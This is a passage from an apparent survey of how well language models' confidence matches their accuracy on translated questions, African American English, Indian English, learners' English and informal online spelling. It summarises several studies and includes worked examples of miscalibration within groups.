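Models can be poorly calibrated even on well-translated questions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested models from eight families on multiple-choice questions that people had translated from English. Confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The table gives results for four of the models on exam questions in English and 14 other languages.

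| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

All eight models had a lower AUROC in the other languages than in English, and all except Olmo3 had a higher ECE. Aya, which was trained for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English, while LLaMA3 was generally underconfident outside English.

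LLaMA3's underconfidence may partly depend on how Zhou and colleagues computed the probabilities. Its accuracy in the other languages averaged 41.5%, so an ECE of 0.231 from underconfidence alone would mean an average confidence of about 0.18. But if the probabilities of four options add to 1, the largest must be at least 0.25. So some probability probably went to tokens other than the option codes, as it did in Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, where this also made models look underconfident. But Zhou and colleagues report that the gap between English and other languages persists when they score the options differently.

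People translated the questions, so machine translation errors can't explain the gap. The models' training is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues found that the last layer gave the best calibrated probabilities in English, but slightly earlier layers did better in most of the other languages. They suggest that training centred on English has adapted the last layer to English at the expense of other languages.

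This effect of language applies when a user's question reaches the model in German. If a program first translates the question into English, the model works in its strongest language, but translation errors may change what the question asks. Zhou and colleagues measured calibration only for questions left in their original language. Ravichander and colleagues used translated questions but measured only the quality of the answers. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier confidence study by Xue and colleagues, which used machine-translated questions in five languages, so its results could reflect either the model's ability in each language or translation errors.

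The NoiseQA questions could help separate the effect of language from the effect of translation, because they exist in the original English, in professional translations and in machine translations back into English. An experimenter could give all three versions to one multilingual model and record its accuracy and confidence. Comparing calibration on the original and the professional German version would mainly show the effect of the language, and comparing the original with the English machine translation would mainly show the effect of translation. Good paraphrases would have to be analysed separately from wrong translations, since nearly a third of BERT's failures on questions translated from Hindi involved no change in the correct answer.

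## Spelling of dialect speakers, language learners and social media users

A lot of nonstandard writing comes directly from people, not from a scanner, speech recogniser or translation system. Tests often mix dialect spelling, learners' errors and informal online spelling, which have different causes.

Dialect spelling belongs to a language variety with its own rules, so it is not surface corruption like typos and scanning errors. Speakers of African American English (AAE) may write "Imma stay in my room" where standard American English has "I'm going to stay in my room". "Imma" is the form the writer intended, not an error for "I'm going to". *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six language models, gives this example and puts the number of AAE speakers at over 30 million.

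A learner who writes "informations" or leaves out "the" has made a mistake while trying to write standard English. Informal spelling online, such as "tmrw" for "tomorrow" or "sooo" for "so", is usually deliberate: the writer knows the standard form but wants to save time or set a tone. Such spellings also affect how readers see the writer. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares how people and language models respond to them.

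A single message can contain dialect spelling, a learner's error, social media spelling and a typo, but these differ in how much doubt they leave about the writer's meaning. A learner's error can leave even a careful reader unsure which word the writer meant, while "Imma" ("I'm going to") is clear to people who know the dialect. A model that often misreads "Imma" should still report lower confidence, but better training could correct the misreading.

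### Calibration within a group

Good calibration over all users does not guarantee good calibration for each group of writers. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes a group by a function g(x) that is 1 if input x belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. Groups can overlap, so the same message can count as learner's English and as social media text. A model is calibrated within the group if, at every level of confidence p,

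$$P(\text{right}\mid \text{confidence}=p,\; g(x)=1)=p$$

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 texts, always with a confidence of 0.80.

| Group | Texts | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard spelling | 900 | 0.80 | 738 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Nonstandard spelling | 100 | 0.80 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All texts | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

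Over all the texts, the model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but on nonstandard texts it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Its slight underconfidence on the much larger group of standard texts cancels this out. If software acts on every answer with a confidence of at least 0.80, it makes a mistake on 18% of the standard texts and 38% of the nonstandard ones.

A single temperature can't fix this, because one fitted to all 1,000 texts would be exactly 1 and change nothing. If each question has two options, the right temperature is 0.91 for the standard texts and 2.83 for the nonstandard ones. To apply both, a developer would have to sort users by how they write. The correction would also be uncertain, because with only 100 nonstandard texts, the 95% interval for the overconfidence runs from roughly 8 to 28 points.

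*Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports a case of such cancelling. The calibration error was low over all the data, but the error within each data source averaged 0.035, more than twice the overall error, because the model was overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. Temperatures fitted to each source would have ranged from about 0.25 to 2.5. These groups are sources of test questions, not dialects. When languages were compared, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied hardly more than chance would explain. A difference in language does not always produce a difference in calibration, so the groups that matter have to be found by measurement.

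### Exam questions in African American English

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite exam and logic questions in African American English, following 11 grammar rules. They gave both versions to seven models, which reasoned in writing before answering.

All seven models were less accurate on the AAE versions in every subject area. The average loss, calculated from the published scores, was 11.0 points in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and mathematics, and 3.8 in logical reasoning. Some of the loss may have come from changes in meaning when the questions were rewritten in AAE. When the researchers converted the AAE questions back to standard English, they found 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals.

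The researchers also calculated the entropy of the models' answers, a measure related to confidence. They used 100 exam questions in each version and collected ten answers per question.

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, AAE | Entropy, standard | Entropy, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
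| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

Entropy rose in every model as accuracy fell, so answers were less stable on the AAE questions, which is the right direction for a calibrated system. The models' written explanations also used more tentative wording for the AAE versions and more words expressing certainty for the standard ones.

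But these results don't show whether the models' uncertainty rose enough. Entropy can't be converted into sampling agreement. Ten answers split five to five have an entropy of 0.69 and an agreement of 0.5, but ten answers split seven, one, one and one have both higher entropy (0.94) and higher agreement (0.7). Zhou, Wan and colleagues did not compare uncertainty with correctness question by question, so there is no ECE or AUROC for either version.

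### Probabilities without right answers

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, worked with log probabilities. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a version in standard English that people had written to express the same intent. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and rudeness. For each trait and each possible rating s, the researchers compared the probability of that rating for the two versions of every tweet:

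$$Q(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{P_{\text{AAE},i}(s)}{P_{\text{standard},i}(s)}$$

A positive Q means the rating is more probable for the AAE version. In Llama 3.1 8B, Q was 0.62 for a politeness rating of 2, so this low rating was typically almost twice as probable for the AAE tweets (e^0.62 = 1.86).

This measure can detect differences that don't appear in the final ratings. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 4 for one version of a tweet and 0.6 for the other, both versions receive a 4. Kondapally and colleagues describe this as a difference in confidence and warn that it could disadvantage people when software ranks job candidates by such scores. The bias was larger when a model rated both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardized difference between the ratings grew by 52% on average.

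The result is evidence of prejudice in the models' judgements, but it can't be evidence of poor calibration. Nobody can say whether "4" is the correct politeness rating of a tweet, so the models' probabilities can't be compared with their accuracy.

### Sentiment labels that change with the dialect

The 2026 audit started from 17,479 real tweets in AAE. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each into standard English and then back into AAE. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled all three versions as positive, negative or neutral.

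A changed label could mean that the translation altered the message. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at tweets whose label was the same for the original and the back-translation, and whose back-translation native speakers had judged natural. Among these, they measured how often the standard version also received that label:

$$P(y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{standard}}\mid y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{back}})$$

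The next table gives the share of tweets whose label changed. The last column is an estimate, not in the paper, of how often a model gave different labels to the two AAE versions. It is calculated from the published scores and assumes that the tweets checked by native speakers are typical of the rest.

| Model | AAE and standard, all tweets | AAE and standard, stable tweets | Two AAE versions (estimate) |
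|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.1% | 13.4% | 3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 18.6% | 17.3% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.5% | 18.5% | 8% |
| Phi-3 14B | 22.0% | 20.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 50.9% | 41.7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.2% | 47.5% | 47% |

Depending on the model, between 13% and 48% of the stable tweets received a different label in standard English. This is good evidence of a dialect effect for the first four models, which changed their label far more often when the dialect changed than when a tweet was reworded within AAE. The evidence is weak for the last two models because they also changed their label in nearly half of the cases when both versions were in AAE, so most of their instability may be unrelated to dialect. Even on the stable tweets, a model that assigned labels at random would change 67% of the labels.

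The audit measured agreement between labels, not calibration, because it had no correct labels for the tweets and didn't record the models' confidence. Agreement still limits accuracy. If both versions of a tweet have the same correct label and a model labels them differently, at least one of its labels is wrong. Across both versions of the stable tweets, at most 76% of Llama 3.1 70B's labels can therefore be correct, and at most 93% of Gemma 3's. A model whose average confidence in these labels was above its limit would be overconfident, but this would not show which version caused the overconfidence.

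In the audit, all six models also assigned a higher probability to continuations in standard English than to those in AAE, even after a text in AAE. For Phi-4, perplexity was 124 on AAE continuations and 27 on standard ones, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 0.008 and 0.037. If a model writes an answer in AAE, its token-probability confidence could therefore be low because of the dialect, whether or not the answer is right. Multiple-choice questions with letter codes avoid this problem because the codes are the same in both dialects.

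### A well-calibrated result on Indian English

Only one experiment covered here compares confidence with correctness on dialect text, and it found good calibration. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial decision model that returns a probability for each label, along with two small open decision models and 19 language models. One task was to identify dialect features in Indian English.

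Jev was better calibrated on this task than on comparable ones, contrary to a preregistered prediction. Its ECE was 0.063 on Indian English, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other short-text tasks. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 92.2% of the time. Its accuracy was also good. It was right in 106 cases where the best language model was wrong, and the reverse happened in 40.

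The task had only 266 items, but a small sample tends to make ECE too high. With 266 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.06. Jev's result is therefore compatible with very good calibration. The registered prediction also makes it less likely that the researchers picked a lucky figure afterwards.

The other models in the experiment were much worse calibrated than Jev on Indian English, with the next lowest ECE at 0.181. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had median ECEs between 0.066 and 0.075 over 15 tasks, so each one's ECE on the dialect task was more than twice its median. They stated their confidence in words, while Jev's confidence came from its probabilities, so the difference may come from the method as well as the model.

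Ibrahim and Zaki caution that one test on one dialect isn't enough to certify fairness, and call for a fuller audit across dialects and languages before anyone claims equal treatment. The question was also about the dialect itself, so text with obvious dialect features may have been easier to label. In addition, the comparison is between different tasks, and calibration can vary greatly between tasks for reasons unrelated to dialect. Jev's ECE, for example, was 0.538 on a task about empathy. A direct test would use the same questions about the same content, written in Indian and in standard English.

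Experiments on AAE found clear losses of accuracy and consistency but did not measure calibration. The experiment on Indian English did measure it, and the result is encouraging for one model. That result neither confirms nor rules out the kind of overconfidence in the worked example.

### Learners' English

Several recent experiments measure how well models respond to learners' English, but no study found so far measures calibration on it. Researchers also simulate the learners' texts, because they need the same question in good and bad English.

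*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* rewrote exam questions from MMLU in beginners' English, following patterns typical of speakers of eight languages. It then added keyboard typos to both the standard and the rewritten questions. The table gives accuracy, with the range across the eight language backgrounds.

| Model | Standard English | 1 typo per 10 words | 7 typos per 10 words | Learner's English | Learner's English, 7 typos per 10 words |
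|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 68.8–73.7% | 64.1–68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 65.8–69.6% | 61.9–64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% | 55.3–58.8% | 49.5–52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 50.1% | 47.6–50.2% | 41.9–42.8% |

Beginners' English without any typos lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by 12 to 17 points, while seven typos per ten words lowered it by five. French learners' patterns reduced accuracy the least, and those of Arabic and Spanish speakers reduced it the most. The model's average confidence would have to fall by the same 12 to 17 points to keep pace with accuracy, but the experiment did not measure confidence.

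The effects of learner's English and typos combined differently in different models. When the learner's English followed the patterns of Arabic speakers, ChatGPT-5.2 lost 16.9 points of accuracy from it, 4.9 from typos and 21.6 from both, which is close to the sum of the separate losses. Llama 3 8B lost an average of 20.6 points from learner's English and 19.1 from typos, but only 26.9 from both, because a second change made less difference once the first had lowered its accuracy that far.

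Part of the loss from learner's English may be unavoidable, because exam questions depend on exact wording and beginners' grammar and vocabulary can make them ambiguous even for a person. The order was reversed on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions about its form, and heavy typos did more harm than learner's English. ChatGPT-5.2's score fell from 0.784 to 0.643 with learner's English and to 0.529 with heavy typos.

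*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also found that spelling errors in the prompt lowered translation quality more than any other kind of error, while phrasing typical of second-language speakers did no significant harm. A translation request may be easy to recognise even when it is phrased awkwardly, whereas a change to an exam question can affect its meaning.

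For everyday writing tasks, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate the parts of fluency. They had a language model translate each of a set of real prompts by Chinese users into English at various levels of skill. The instructions set separate levels, from 1 to 4, for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting). The researchers gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the responses from 1 to 5.

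A one-level increase in one quality of the prompt was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the response's grade, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and grammar. The models rarely copied misspellings into their responses, but they tended to match the prompt's level of organization and vocabulary.

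These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that surface mistakes matter less than higher-level qualities, because mechanics was among the qualities with the largest effect on the grade. Surface errors had little effect on the spelling and grammar of the responses, but they were still associated with worse responses overall. The grades are uncertain, since their correlation with human grades was only 0.55. They also measure quality, not the share of right answers, so one would have to decide what counts as a correct response before measuring calibration.

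### Informal spelling online

There is even less evidence on social media spelling. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that spelling correction tools are often insufficient for social media text. One reason is probably that writers there keep inventing new spellings, which a list of known misspellings can't cover.

Large language models seem to depend less than earlier systems did on tools that standardize text. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites several studies in which they did better than earlier models on nonstandard text from users, without special training or prior standardization. Large language models' training data includes large amounts of web text, in which "tmrw" probably appears many times. The cited results are evidence of better performance, but they don't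 show that the models are better calibrated.

BERT was well calibrated on Twitter messages before researchers added noise to them. But that result covers all the messages together, so BERT could still have been poorly calibrated on a group with unusual spelling, as in the example of 1,000 texts above.

### Separating spelling from grammar, vocabulary and topic

None of the results on AAE isolates the effect of spelling. Zhou, Wan and colleagues left out spellings that imitate pronunciation, such as "dat" for "that", because an earlier conversion method had overused them. Their experiment therefore tests grammar. The paired tweets used by the 2026 audit and by Kondapally and colleagues can differ in spelling, grammar and vocabulary at once.

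The audit grouped the AAE texts by their grammatical features and measured how strongly the models preferred a standard continuation for each group. The preference was strongest for features of sentence structure, especially double negatives such as "ain't nobody". It was weaker for auxiliary verbs and markers of habitual or completed action. None of the groups covered spelling, so the analysis can't show how much spelling contributes to the preference.

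Comparing two versions of the same message, one in African American English (AAE) and one in standard English, removes most differences in topic, provided that the translation is faithful. If researchers compared unrelated tweets instead, a difference in calibration could arise because one set was about football and the other about politics.

To isolate spelling, an experimenter could write each question in four versions: standard, with only the spelling changed, with only the grammar and vocabulary changed, and with everything changed. The measure that *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* uses for typos and learner's English would then show whether the effects overlap:

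$$\delta=(\Delta_{\text{spelling}}+\Delta_{\text{grammar}})-\Delta_{\text{both}}$$

Here, each Δ could be the increase in overconfidence compared with the standard version. If spelling alone adds 3 points of overconfidence, grammar and vocabulary together add 8, and all three add 9, then δ is 2, so the two effects partly overlap.

However, the separation can never be complete. The spelling "Imma" also stands for a grammatical construction. "Finna", which means "about to", has no standard spelling, so replacing it means choosing different words. Some of the four versions would also look odd. Few people write "dat" in an otherwise formal sentence, and a model might respond to the oddness instead of the dialect.

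### The case against correcting dialect

With misspelled French, a spelling checker recovered some of the lost accuracy by restoring what the writer meant to type. Since models do better on standard English, one could similarly convert dialect into it before the model reads the text. But an AAE speaker who types "Imma" meant to type it, so the conversion would change the writer's intended wording rather than restore it.

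Correction can also change the meaning. In AAE, "He be working" means that he works regularly. If a program replaces it with "He is working", the sentence now means that he is working at this moment. Whether he is at work now can't be determined from the original sentence, but a model that receives the corrected one will probably answer yes with high confidence. As with a misheard word in a speech transcript, nothing in the corrected text shows that there was any doubt. Zhou, Wan and colleagues note that models may explain "He be working" as a relaxed form of standard English, so a model used to convert AAE into standard English could easily make this mistake.

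*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that converting dialect erases it without removing the model's bias. This matters most when a model continues or edits what a person has written, because the result no longer sounds like that person. The paper cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses AAE. The objection has less force if a program converts a text only to classify it and the user never sees the converted version, though the conversion must still preserve the meaning.

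Prompt instructions can reduce the difference without rewriting the user's text. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues added an instruction about recognising the dialect, the gap in GPT-4's accuracy on exam questions shrank from 10.7 to 6.9 points, partly because its accuracy on standard English fell slightly. Combining several instructions reduced the gap to 4.8 points and improved accuracy on both versions.

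The 2026 audit changed the model's internal states instead. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for AAE and standard versions of the same texts. While a model processed new text, they added a multiple of this difference to its hidden states in four layers. Agreement between the sentiment labels of the two versions then rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics moved by at most 2.5 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. No one has tested how either approach affects confidence.

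A developer could also keep the original text, create a standard version and have the model answer both. If the answers differ, the system could lower its confidence or send the case to a person. In the audit, the answers differ for about 15% of the tweets with Gemma 3 and more than half with Llama 3.1 70B. The tweets have no correct labels, so it is unknown whether these are the ones the models get wrong.
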